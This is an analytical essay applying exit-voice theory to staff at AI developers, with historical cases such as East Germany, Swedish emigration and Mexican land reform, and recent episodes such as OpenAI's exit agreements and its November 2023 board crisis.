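Suppose that organising costs a developer's staff 0.2 and that the leaders would be left with 0.2 if the staff went. Staff who could get 0.5 elsewhere are offered 0.5. Bargaining would raise this to 0.65, but they don't organise because the gain of 0.15 is less than the cost. Staff who could get only 0.3 elsewhere are offered 0.3. Bargaining raises this to 0.55, so they organise and end up with 0.35 after the cost. Staff with better prospects elsewhere are less likely to organise but still do better.

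This helps settle an old disagreement about whether exit weakens or strengthens voice. A better outside option gives people less reason to organise, but once they have organised, it strengthens their bargaining position.

By contrast, staff gain more from organising when leaders depend on them more. If departures would leave the leaders with 0.05 instead of 0.2, even the staff with the better prospects would gain 0.225 by bargaining and would organise. People whom leaders can easily spare gain little by organising. Gehlbach suggests that this partly explains why many Russian workers in the 1990s quietly accepted long delays in their pay. The worst delays were at employers that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving.

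Leaders in this model always gain by making it harder to organise, leaving aside the burden of suppression, because organised members get more. But making it harder to leave can reduce the leaders' share. Suppose the developer above gives its staff share awards that they forfeit if they resign, which lowers the value of leaving from 0.5 to 0.3. The staff now organise, and the leaders' share falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the company had also raised the cost of organising to 0.3, for example by punishing critics, the staff would have stayed quiet and the leaders would have kept 0.7. Dictators sometimes let people emigrate instead, while cracking down on dissent at home.

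Gehlbach also distinguishes two possible effects of loyalty. If it only makes leaving painful, the leaders can offer less and the members end up worse off. If it makes members more willing to organise, they can gain. For example, if organising reduced their payoff by 0.1 instead of 0.2, the staff with an outside option of 0.5 would organise and be left with 0.55. A researcher's attachment to her company's mission could have either effect.

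Nobody leaves in Gehlbach's model, because the leaders know exactly what each offer is worth to the members, who are all alike. Real organisations do lose people, and this can matter a great deal, as it did in East Germany in 1989. When Hungary opened its border with the West, tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. In the model, easier exit makes organising less attractive, yet many of those who stayed protested in the streets, and by December the government was negotiating with the opposition.

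Gehlbach offers several explanations. Protest had become less dangerous, since the Soviet Union had not intervened when Poland and Hungary reformed. The exodus was also hurting the government more, which improved the protesters' bargaining position. And the departures may have shown those who remained that the government was weak or that their neighbours were unhappy too. The model leaves out this last effect because it assumes that everyone is fully informed. In a study that Gehlbach cites, protest across East German districts rose with emigration up to a point, but was lower where emigration was very high.

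### Schoppa's objection

According to Gehlbach, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa argued from Japanese experience that organisations respond to pressure when very few people leave or when very many do, but not in between. Schoppa therefore disagrees that, if the power of voice comes from the threat to leave, people should want leaving to be as easy as possible.

Schoppa objects that both models skip the hardest part of politics, getting people to act together. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they set this problem aside, and Gehlbach assumes that people will organise whenever it would benefit them as a group. Schoppa thinks people organise more often when they have no way to leave. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, nobody can do without water or buy it elsewhere, so a great many people share a grievance they can't escape on their own. Each knows that the others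 are in the same position, and once some begin to protest, others join because they expect enough people to take part.

Neighbours, workmates and club members who stay for years also build ties, which they can use to persuade each other to take part in protests. Where people come and go easily, these ties are weaker. Schoppa concludes that an organisation is most responsive when leaving is either very easy or almost impossible. In the wide range between, people who might have led a protest can find a tolerable way out, but too few leave to alarm the organisation's leaders. He therefore warns that giving people a little more choice among a few similar providers may reduce their influence.

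Schoppa's claim that costly exit encourages voice is a stronger objection to the game than to Gehlbach's model. In the game, a researcher with no better option always gets nothing. In Gehlbach's model, staff for whom leaving is worth 0 would organise at a cost of 0.2 and win 0.4, because the leaders still lose something if talks break down. Gehlbach's model therefore already allows for Schoppa's claim, but it leaves out the possibility that staying together lowers the cost of organising.

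Clark and colleagues can partly answer this because they define exit so broadly that it includes voting against the government or putting in less effort at work. By that definition, the water protesters could threaten exit without moving house, by withdrawing the obedience the dictator relies on. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "exit" means. If it means only leaving, as it does for Hirschman, Schoppa is right that people who cannot leave may still have power, provided they can act together and somebody needs their cooperation.

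His other criticism, which does not depend on definitions, is that the game assumes both sides know everything and one side's gain is the other's loss, so complaint can work only as a threat. Real leaders often don't know how a policy affects people, and sometimes they want the same thing as their critics. An AI developer's managers do not want a catastrophe either. If a researcher shows them that a monitoring system misses half of what it should catch, they may fix it because they are glad to know, whether or not she has another job to go to.

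METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models would automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. It criticised the staff survey on which the argument partly rested, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review beside an updated one and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR could not leave as an employee or shareholder could, but it could have refused to review later reports, which may have given it some leverage. Its criticism was also useful to a company that wanted its risk estimates to be right.

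## How leaving can remove the people who would object

A researcher who finds that a monitoring system misses half of what it should catch can tell her managers only while she works there. After she resigns, somebody else has to notice the fault and be willing to complain about it. Hirschman feared that the people who leave a declining organisation first are often those whose complaints would have done the most good. In this pattern, called selective departure, those who care most about the decline leave before the rest. His best-known example was a railway.

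### Nigerian railways and public schools

In the 1960s, lorries were taking freight from the Nigerian state railway, including loads that should have suited trains best, such as peanuts bound for ports some 800 miles from the fields. Hirschman concluded that the lorries had made the railway managers' lives easier. The merchants who minded most about bad service switched to road transport and had no further reason to complain. *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy* (Labaree, 2021) calls these departures a safety valve. Unlike the baker's shop, the railway was a government agency whose public funding did not fall in proportion to its traffic, so its managers had less work for the same money.

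The railway was a state agency that answered to politicians, so losing customers did it little harm, but angry customers could have done it a lot. If the merchants had been unable to switch to lorries, they would have had to press the government for reforms that it found politically awkward.

Labaree thinks American public schools can end up like the railway because they also depend on politics. When teaching gets worse, the parents who mind most may move their children to private schools. Those parents would also have been the most likely to attend meetings and pester the school board.

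Hirschman compared a fall in quality with a rise in price to explain why the customers who care most about quality leave first when it declines. Suppose the teaching at a free public school gets worse, and a private school nearby offers the old standard for $5,000 a year. A family that would pay $8,000 to avoid the decline leaves, while a family that would pay only $500 stays. If the public school had instead kept its standards and started charging a fee, the family that cared little about teaching would have been the first to look for something cheaper.

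Leaving removes the most demanding members only if they have somewhere better to go. When an expensive private school declines, the parents who care most about teaching may find only worse schools nearby, so they stay and complain. Hirschman therefore expected voice to be strongest in the best organisations, and worse organisations to lose their most demanding members to better ones.

If he was right, a worried researcher at the AI developer with the strictest safety commitments should stay and argue longer than an equally worried one at a laxer company, because she has no stricter developer to join. She might still leave for a university or government institute if she would be content there.

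### The lazy monopoly

Hirschman thought that what he called lazy monopolies were at least as common as the overcharging kind that economists usually object to. The managers of a lazy monopoly prefer a quiet life to higher profits, so they are glad when their most critical customers leave, though a greedy monopolist would charge those customers more. He mentioned electricity companies in poor countries whose supply is so unreliable that the most demanding customers install their own generators. Everyone else still has power cuts, but the people best placed to complain no longer need to.

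A lazy monopoly benefits from a little competition if its competitors attract the customers most likely to complain. Some rulers have gone further and paid their critics to leave. Hirschman described a Colombian law that paid former presidents in pesos if they stayed home and the same number of US dollars if they lived abroad, at a time when a dollar was worth between five and ten pesos.

In the formal game between a developer and a researcher, the developer always loses something when the researcher leaves. A lazy monopoly gains something when she leaves, so her threat to resign has no force, and the managers might even offer her a generous severance payment.

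No leading AI developer could treat its whole staff this way, because it needs scarce skills that its rivals also want. But it could be lazy about one part of its work. Managers may depend heavily on the engineers who train the models but see the people who question each release as a nuisance. If one of these critics resigns, the developer loses no immediate revenue and faces less resistance to its next release.

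### How loyalty delays departure

Loyalty partly counteracts selective departure by delaying the exit of the people who care most, which gives them time to complain. Hirschman observed that loyal members usually stay in the hope that they or someone else can put things right.

Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful where it seemed least reasonable, between organisations so similar that switching is easy. If a city has two similar football clubs and supporters feel no attachment to either, one bad season could send a club's supporters to its rival before the directors had time to replace the manager. Where the alternatives are very different or far away, most people stay anyway and loyalty adds little. AI developers probably resemble the football clubs. A researcher can often do much the same work for a rival across town, so loyalty to her employer may be the main thing that keeps her there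 long enough to object.

The delay is only useful if she speaks during it. Managers can't tell a loyal member who says nothing from one who hasn't noticed the problem. As in the formal game, she also has to be willing to leave in the end. A threat to resign may be more persuasive from someone known to be attached to the organization, because colleagues can see how much she would be giving up.

Some organisations produce loyalty by requiring large sacrifices from people who join. Hirschman suggested that these members resist admitting that the organisation is getting worse, because they would also have to admit their own mistake. He expected them to protest harder than others once they admitted the decline, to show that joining had been worthwhile. A researcher who turned down a larger salary because she believed in a company's mission has made such a sacrifice. She might be slow to accept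 that a revised safety commitment is weaker than the old one, and then lead the opposition to the next revision.

### A letter that needs forty names

Suppose a developer with 100 staff plans to weaken a safety commitment, and the board will reconsider if at least 40 staff sign an objection. Twenty staff care strongly about the commitment, and 90 per cent of them would sign. Another 30 care moderately, and 60 per cent of them would sign. The other 50 care little, and 10 per cent of them would sign.

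| | Strong | Moderate | Little | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 18 of 20 | 18 of 30 | 5 of 50 | 41 |
| Ten of the strongest leave and people who care little replace them | 9 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 6 of 60 | 33 |
| The same ten leave, and this shocks the moderates | 9 of 10 | 27 of 30 | 6 of 60 | 42 |

The letter succeeds by one name if everyone stays. If ten of the strongest objectors leave first, it falls seven names short, although the company is as large as before and nobody who remains has changed their mind. In the last row, the departures persuade more moderates that something is wrong, so 90 per cent of moderates sign and the letter does slightly better than if nobody had left.

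Each time somebody who cares little replaces a strong objector, the letter loses 0.8 of a signature on average, so more moderates must sign for it to succeed. If five objectors leave, 70 per cent of the moderates must sign. If ten leave, about 83 per cent must, or 25 of the 30. A few departures can therefore help the objectors if they alarm enough moderates into signing, but if 17 leave, the letter fails even if every moderate signs.

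Loyalty would help here if it kept the ten strong objectors at the company until the letter had gone round, because the letter would then get its 41 names. But if they stayed for a year and nobody wrote a letter, they would have given the company a year of their skills and reputation without changing anything.

The example does not show which effect is usually larger, the loss of objectors or the alarm among those who remain. Researchers have studied this question most closely in states, where people leave by emigrating and exercise voice through protests, strikes and votes.

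### East Germany before and during 1989

For most of East Germany's history, emigration and protest were alternatives, much as Hirschman had expected in 1970. East Germans who detested the government could hope to reach West Germany, which shared their language and would accept them as citizens, whereas discontented Poles had no equivalent country to go to. Dissent remained comparatively weak in East Germany.

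Even after it built the Berlin Wall, the East German government could still remove some opponents by choosing who received permission to leave. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* examines these decisions one applicant at a time, using more than 20,000 pages of emigration applications from the state archives. Active opposition made both approval and punishment for applying more likely. Pensioners found it easier than others to leave, and professionals found it harder. The authorities seem to have been most willing to lose people who caused trouble or whose work they could spare, while the punishments discouraged others from protesting as a way to get to the West.

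In 1989 emigration and protest grew together in East Germany. Hirschman (1993) returned to his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* because he saw that this combination had brought down the government. *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* quotes his account of the Monday meetings at a church in Leipzig. People who hoped to emigrate had been chanting "We want out". On 4 September somebody shouted back "I'm staying here", and a week later a crowd adopted it as a slogan. The two groups were at first rather hostile to each other, but they eventually merged under the slogan "We are the people".

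Leaving is normally a private act, and Hirschman thought it mattered that in 1989 so many East Germans tried to leave at the same time and in the same places. In early October thousands gathered at Dresden's main station, hoping to board trains that were carrying refugees from Prague to the West, and fought with the police who held them back. People who had only wanted to leave became part of a public demonstration. The exodus also alarmed loyal citizens who had never thought of leaving, and some of them spoke up for the first time, like moderates who start to sign the letter.

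The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) wrote the study of East German districts that Gehlbach cites, in which protest rose with emigration only up to a point. They argued that those who remain learn from departures that others share their discontent, but that each departure also removes somebody from the circle of friends and colleagues through which people recruit each other to a protest. The first effect is stronger initially, but the second outweighs it when departures become very numerous. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff 2006) developed the argument into a general account of the revolution. The letter has the same rise and fall if the first few departures are enough to shock the moderates.

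Before the revolution of 1989, the East German government had to accept a reform that forced it to issue more exit visas. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* finds that the extra emigration reduced participation in the 1989 protests. Applying for a visa was so arduous that only the most determined persisted, and the government learned from the applications who its likely troublemakers were. It could let some go and punish or win over others. The study also finds that each departure made other people want to leave, and that this new demand offset part of the loss.

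These findings are compatible if the earlier emigrants left one at a time, through a procedure the government controlled, while those of 1989 left suddenly and in public. Before the exodus began, the visa reform had removed some of the people most likely to protest. The exodus then provoked enough of those who remained into protesting to make up for the loss.

### Swedish emigrants and the labour movement

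About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the average population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, most of them to the United States. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) asked whether the places they left became more or less politically active. Simply comparing areas with high and low emigration could mislead, because people may have left the places where powerful landlords made organising hardest.

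The two economists therefore looked for something that pushed people to emigrate but had no other connection with later politics. Frosts during the growing season ruined harvests in the 1860s and set off the first wave of departures. A bad frost led to more emigration from places near Gothenburg and Malmö, the two main emigration ports, because the journey was cheaper from there. Many of the first emigrants later sent tickets home, so the same places went on losing people for decades. Karadja and Prawitz used only the extra emigration caused by the combination of frost and a nearby port, and controlled separately for frost and for distance to the port. As a check, they looked at frosts outside the growing season, which did not spoil harvests, and found no effect on emigration or later politics.

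Across about 2,400 municipalities, doubling emigration raised membership of the labour movement (the unions and the Social Democratic Party) by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality to the edge of the top tenth. Ten per cent more emigration raised participation in the general strike of 1909 by about 0.3 points, the left's share of the vote by 1.2 points and turnout by 0.8 points. Doubling emigration also raised municipal welfare spending in 1919 by about 40 per cent of the average. Spending was already higher where more people had emigrated in 1918, when rich residents still had up to 40 votes each, which suggests that local elites had made concessions.

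The paper's favoured explanation is that emigration gave the people who stayed a better alternative. Swedish employers sacked, evicted and blacklisted union members, so joining a union was dangerous. A worker with a cousin in Minnesota had somewhere to go if his employer found out. This credible exit helped even workers who never left. The increase in the membership rate was too large to be explained by the departure of people who would never have joined a union, which would have raised the rate without making anybody more active.

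The estimates are in dispute. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a comment on the original study, concludes that no relationship between emigration and politics remains once the problems with the method are corrected. In an earlier version, he also argued that errors in the emigration records had biased the results. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom’s “Exit, Voice and Political Change”*, replied that his own proposed test contradicted his reasoning about those errors. The precise figures are therefore a weak basis for any general rule. The historical evidence that Swedish unions encouraged emigration, and that the option to emigrate made joining a union less risky, does not depend on the frost-based estimates.

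### Land reform in Mexico

The political scientist Emily Sellars found the opposite pattern in Mexico. After the revolution of the 1910s, villages could petition the government for land from large estates. Petitioning was dangerous because landowners attacked villagers and officials sometimes punished them while they waited for a decision. Many Mexicans went to work in the United States instead, until the stock market crash of 1929 largely closed that option.

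Sellars compared areas of high and low emigration before and after the crash. Land reform lagged in the high-emigration areas until 1929, and after 1930 the pattern reversed. Returning migrants were important in the movement for land, so some of the change came from their return as well as from the loss of the option to leave. But she found further signs of an "exit valve" in Mexico between 1945 and 1964, when an American programme admitted temporary farm workers, and in El Salvador before and after its war with Honduras in 1969.

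Sellars's explanation, from a 2019 article on emigration and collective action, concerns people's expectations. People who can leave are less willing to take risks for change at home, as Frim-Abrams (2024) reports in *Seminar Summary* from a talk about Sellars's later book. Others know this and lose confidence that a campaign will succeed, so even those who could never emigrate are less likely to join. The authorities then have less reason to give way, which makes leaving even more attractive.

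This effect can be strong enough to defeat the letter even if nobody leaves. Suppose 60 per cent of the moderates will sign if they expect the letter to reach 40 names, and 20 per cent if they don't. A rumour goes round that ten of the strongest objectors have offers from a rival. The moderates work out that the letter would get only 33 names if those ten left, so only six moderates sign. Even if the rumour is false and all ten objectors stay, the letter gets only 29 names.

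Landowners understood that emigration could remove their opponents. According to Frim-Abrams, Sellars told her audience that landowners could either repress peasants who organised or encourage them to emigrate, and keep their land either way.

Comparisons across many countries mostly agree with Sellars. *Exit during crisis* (2009) followed up to 122 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2002. Economic crises tend to push dictatorships towards democracy, but they did so less where citizens had good places to go, as judged by past migration, the wealth of neighbouring countries and a measure of trade links based on geography. *Emigration and Political Contestation* found that higher emigration reduces political violence at home, because it gives people with grievances a way out. Less violence is often welcome, and a quieter country is not necessarily worse governed. But dictators can also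 use this effect deliberately, as China may have done with the artist Ai Weiwei. The authorities jailed him and took his passport in 2011, then unexpectedly returned it in 2015 and let him travel freely.

### Why departures provoke some people and silence others

Visibility explains part of the difference between these cases. Mexican labourers left a few at a time over many years, and a neighbour could not easily tell whether a man had gone because of the landowner or the wages in Texas. Nobody in East Germany could mistake the meaning of the crowds at the station in Dresden. Ten resignations from a company in one week, with a shared public explanation, might move the moderates to 90 per cent, but the same ten spread over two years, each with a polite farewell message, probably wouldn't.

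People who are shocked also need a way to act together. Leipzig had its Monday meetings, and Swedish workers had unions that outlasted the loss of any one member. Mexican villagers had to organise each petition under threat of attack, so a few absent neighbours could make the attempt seem hopeless. This partly answers Schoppa, who thought a moderate amount of exit was the worst for voice. Sweden's unions survived the emigration of a large share of the population over two generations because being able to leave made union membership less dangerous. Being able to leave can help people organise when the main obstacle is fear of their employer, but can do harm when it is doubt that enough others will join.

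The reasons people leave affect who remains. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, compares several waves of emigration. More than a million Germans left for the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848, many of them for political reasons. Where emigration between 1848 and 1854 was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between places), the Nazi share of the vote was later higher by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Earlier and later waves, in which people left mainly for economic reasons, showed no such link. Other differences between those places could explain the result, especially over eighty years. But the contrast between the waves is what we would expect if emigration weakens a country's opposition when political opponents leave, but not when the people leaving only want better wages.

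A company may be more exposed to this than a state, because it chooses who replaces the people who leave. A village that loses its most active petitioners has to wait for others to grow up or move in. A developer can fill ten posts within months, and everyone it hires will have seen the weakened commitment and accepted the job anyway. If the ten replacements had the same mix of views as the original staff, the letter would get 36 names, still too few. The letter would return to 41 names only if the company hired people who cared as strongly as those it had lost, and managers who had just overruled such people might not look for more.

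People who leave do not always fall silent. Karadja and Prawitz list several studies in which emigration to more democratic countries was followed by more democracy or political participation at home, apparently because emigrants passed on what they had learned. They found little sign of this in Sweden, where emigration did not increase membership of the free churches and temperance lodges that American ideas had strongly influenced. If the staff letter accepted signatures from former employees, nine of the ten leavers would probably sign, raising the total from 33 to 42. The board might give those nine signatures less weight, since it no longer needs anything from the signers. Their knowledge also goes out of date. A former employee can describe how the company came to weaken a commitment while she was there, but she hasn't seen how its models have behaved in tests since she left.

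## When a researcher's threat to leave has force

A developer has more reason to listen to a researcher who might leave than to one who has already gone. But as in the formal game, her threat has force only if she can credibly leave and the developer depends on her enough. Her pay, her contract and her other offers determine what leaving is worth to her. The developer's dependence on her is harder to measure and is changing quickly as AI takes over more of the work.

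### What a researcher gives up by leaving

AI developers pay their researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years. A researcher who resigns forfeits whatever has not vested. A rival that wants to hire her can make up the loss with its own shares, but a university or government institute usually can't. Unvested shares therefore discourage her from leaving the industry more than from changing companies.

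Developers have competed for recruits by letting shares vest sooner. OpenAI cut new employees' wait from the usual 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). A recruit who dislikes what she finds there can now leave within a few months and keep some shares.

Even vested shares may be hard to sell if the company is private. Staff have to wait for a tender offer, in which outside investors or the company itself buy shares from them. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way, and roughly 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, according to Allocations' summary of press reports. In 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion more, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans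 remain uncertain*.

Anthropic's staff stopped depending on such offers when the company went public in November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), or about $44 million each on average, though early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. They can't sell everything at once, because lock-up agreements release the shares in stages over about a year. But MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that staff, former staff and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Because former staff were included, a researcher could leave Anthropic and still use that allowance.

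A researcher with $44 million in Anthropic shares can afford to resign without another job. She would lose $4.4 million if Anthropic announced a long pause and its share price fell by 10 per cent. Her shares make it easier for her to leave over a weakened safety commitment, but they also give her a reason not to want the commitment restored.

Rivals' offers can be very large. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally approached leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not match Meta's highest offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Such a policy also discourages threats to leave, since researchers know that an offer from Meta won't get them a rise.

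She would lose more than money by leaving. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers also care about computing power and influence over what gets built. Safety researchers have a particular reason to stay, because they need to study the strongest models. The law professor Peter Salib argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that OpenAI, which then had the best models, was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher who feared AI.

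A researcher on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled foreign workers, also needs an employer to sponsor her. She can switch sponsors, but if she resigns before finding a new one, she normally has at most 60 days to find a job, change her immigration status or leave the country. She can therefore join a rival much more easily than she can take a year off to write about what worried her.

A non-compete clause has the opposite effect, because it bars a former employee from working for rivals for a set period but usually leaves her free to join a university. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, treats such clauses as void in almost all employment contracts. British courts will enforce one if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest of the employer, such as trade secrets. The British rule matters most for Google DeepMind, which is based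 in London. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict non-competes, as well as very high pay, to keep elite researchers. Methods change so fast that six months away from the field puts a researcher at a serious disadvantage.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares. Vox obtained a separation letter that gave staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep those shares. By signing, they promised never to criticise the company. In two cases staff had only seven days to sign, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to consult a lawyer.

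Most people signed. After one man refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his shares but might never have been able to sell them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, also refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Suppose a researcher has $3 million in vested shares and $1 million in unvested ones, and a rival offers her a package worth $1.5 million more than her current pay. If she leaves and signs an agreement to keep quiet, she loses only the unvested shares and comes out $0.5 million ahead. If she leaves without signing, she loses all her shares and ends up $2.5 million behind. Her threat to leave is therefore credible only if she is willing to keep quiet.

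OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised a day after the first Vox report. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. But Vox found his signature, dated April 2023, on documents that gave the company wide powers to cancel former employees' shares or block their sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the report.

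OpenAI then changed the rules in several steps. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that in June the company promised current and former employees equal terms in tender offers. By August, after whistleblowers had complained to the American financial regulator, OpenAI was saying that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, according to the Portland Press Herald (2024).

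OpenAI soon made an exception to its promise of equal treatment. According to Fortune (2024), when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy shares that December, current employees were to have priority over former ones if people wanted to sell more than SoftBank would buy. Under OpenAI's stated rules, people who leave now keep their vested shares and may criticise the company, but they must still keep its secrets. As long as OpenAI stays private, it also decides when they can sell.

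OpenAI's old terms did little to stop a researcher leaving for a rival, but they made it very expensive for her to explain why she had left, so other people had to guess her reasons. Leaks, press reports and anger inside the company ended the terms within a week or so. That was mostly voice, although OpenAI was also competing hard for recruits and had reason to worry about what they would think.

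### What a developer loses when people go

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the staff it hired over the previous two years. Fortune, covering the same report, put the figure at 78 per cent for DeepMind and 67 per cent for OpenAI. It also reported that, compared with moves in the opposite direction, engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic.

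More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Period | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
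| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |

DeepMind's figure had been about 12 in the spring of 2023, so its position has clearly worsened. But the differences between companies partly reflect how fast each is growing. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 researchers and each lose 50 in a year. If one hires 1,100 people and the other 100, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their staff were equally likely to leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022, and DeepMind's by 27 per cent.

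These counts also don't measure how much any one departure hurts. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. A developer depends on a researcher like Jumper partly because others would leave with him. Axios adds that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle those who stay.

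Losing staff has not obviously made DeepMind more cautious. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' cash offers, the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, low morale and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. Others disliked the shift from open-ended science to products, and Zeki's researchers thought tighter rules on publishing might have made the lab less attractive. Managers could keep those who prefer open-ended science by giving them more freedom, but they would have to move faster to keep those who are frustrated at being behind.

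### When models do more of the work

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) says that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic was producing 80 per cent of its code with its own coding tool. The figure had reached 90 per cent by October, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (LeMagIT, 2026), a report on Anthropic's filing for its public offering. Willison also says that OpenAI had used its Sol model to cut the cost of running its services by 20 per cent.

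Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Anthropic's research its models do, because the company redacted much of METR's best evidence of this. But according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Automation can reduce both quantities that give a threat to leave its force. Suppose ten researchers each do 10 per cent of a developer's research. If one leaves and nobody can take over her work, the developer loses 10 per cent of its output. If models then do 90 per cent of the research and the ten researchers do 1 per cent each, the developer loses only 1 per cent when one leaves, and it would keep 90 per cent even if all ten left.

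Rivals with similar models would also need fewer people, so the researcher's outside offers would shrink. According to Axios, some researchers already worry that their bargaining power will fade as AI takes over more of the work, and expect their expertise to command a premium for only a short time longer. A researcher who has sold her shares could still afford to resign, but the company might not mind losing her.

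On the other hand, a few experts may matter more when models can easily do the rest of the work. In the example, the models might need people to choose the experiments and check the results for their 90 per cent. Each of the ten researchers would then direct 9 per cent of the work as well as doing 1 per cent herself, so the developer would still lose 10 per cent if she left. If the developer had kept only two researchers and divided the same work between them, either could halt half of its research by leaving.

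Such leverage lasts as long as no colleague or later model can take over the checking, and very few people have it. Managers can choose two people who agree with them, and pay them enough to stay, much more easily than they can hundreds. The other eight researchers have lost their influence either way. Staff who want a lasting say over safety would therefore do better to obtain enforceable rights while the company still needs them.

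### The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff showed how much power workers can have when a company cannot do without them. At the time, a nonprofit fully controlled the company that built OpenAI's models. Most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake in that company, and Salib describes their main duty as ensuring safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, machines at least as smart as humans) rather than making money for shareholders. The directors could also dismiss the chief executive.

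On Friday 17 November the directors used that power to remove Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.

The venture capital firms Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in OpenAI, and Fortune (2023) judged that their investment could become worthless if Altman and Brockman did not return. Staff also stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because much of their pay was in OpenAI shares.

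Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI unit. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff began signing a letter in which they threatened to join the two men at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone at OpenAI, according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*.

Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 people signed the letter at the outset and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had supported Altman's dismissal three days earlier. The other three directors refused to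 resign.

Microsoft's offer had removed most of the usual drawbacks of leaving. Staff could expect to do similar work with the same colleagues, under the same leader and with plenty of computing power. Each new signature also made it less likely that anyone would have to leave alone. By Monday evening, staff may have felt that refusing to sign was riskier than signing.

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. The letter alleged that when executives urged the directors to resign, the directors answered that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The staff's threat could still have force against a board willing to lose the company, because they would have kept building AI at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority over them. The board could therefore have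 lost OpenAI without making the technology any safer.

Microsoft gained influence whichever way the dispute ended. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed, according to The Decoder (2023). South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft also signalled it would not oppose Altman's return. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would come back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

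### A bad decision corrected, or a safeguard overridden

On one reading, the staff corrected a serious mistake. The directors had dismissed the head of a leading company without giving a detailed reason, even to his employees. The company's executives thought the board should resign, and Sutskever changed sides. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Staff who knew the company well had good reason to distrust directors who seemed ready to let it collapse and would not say why.

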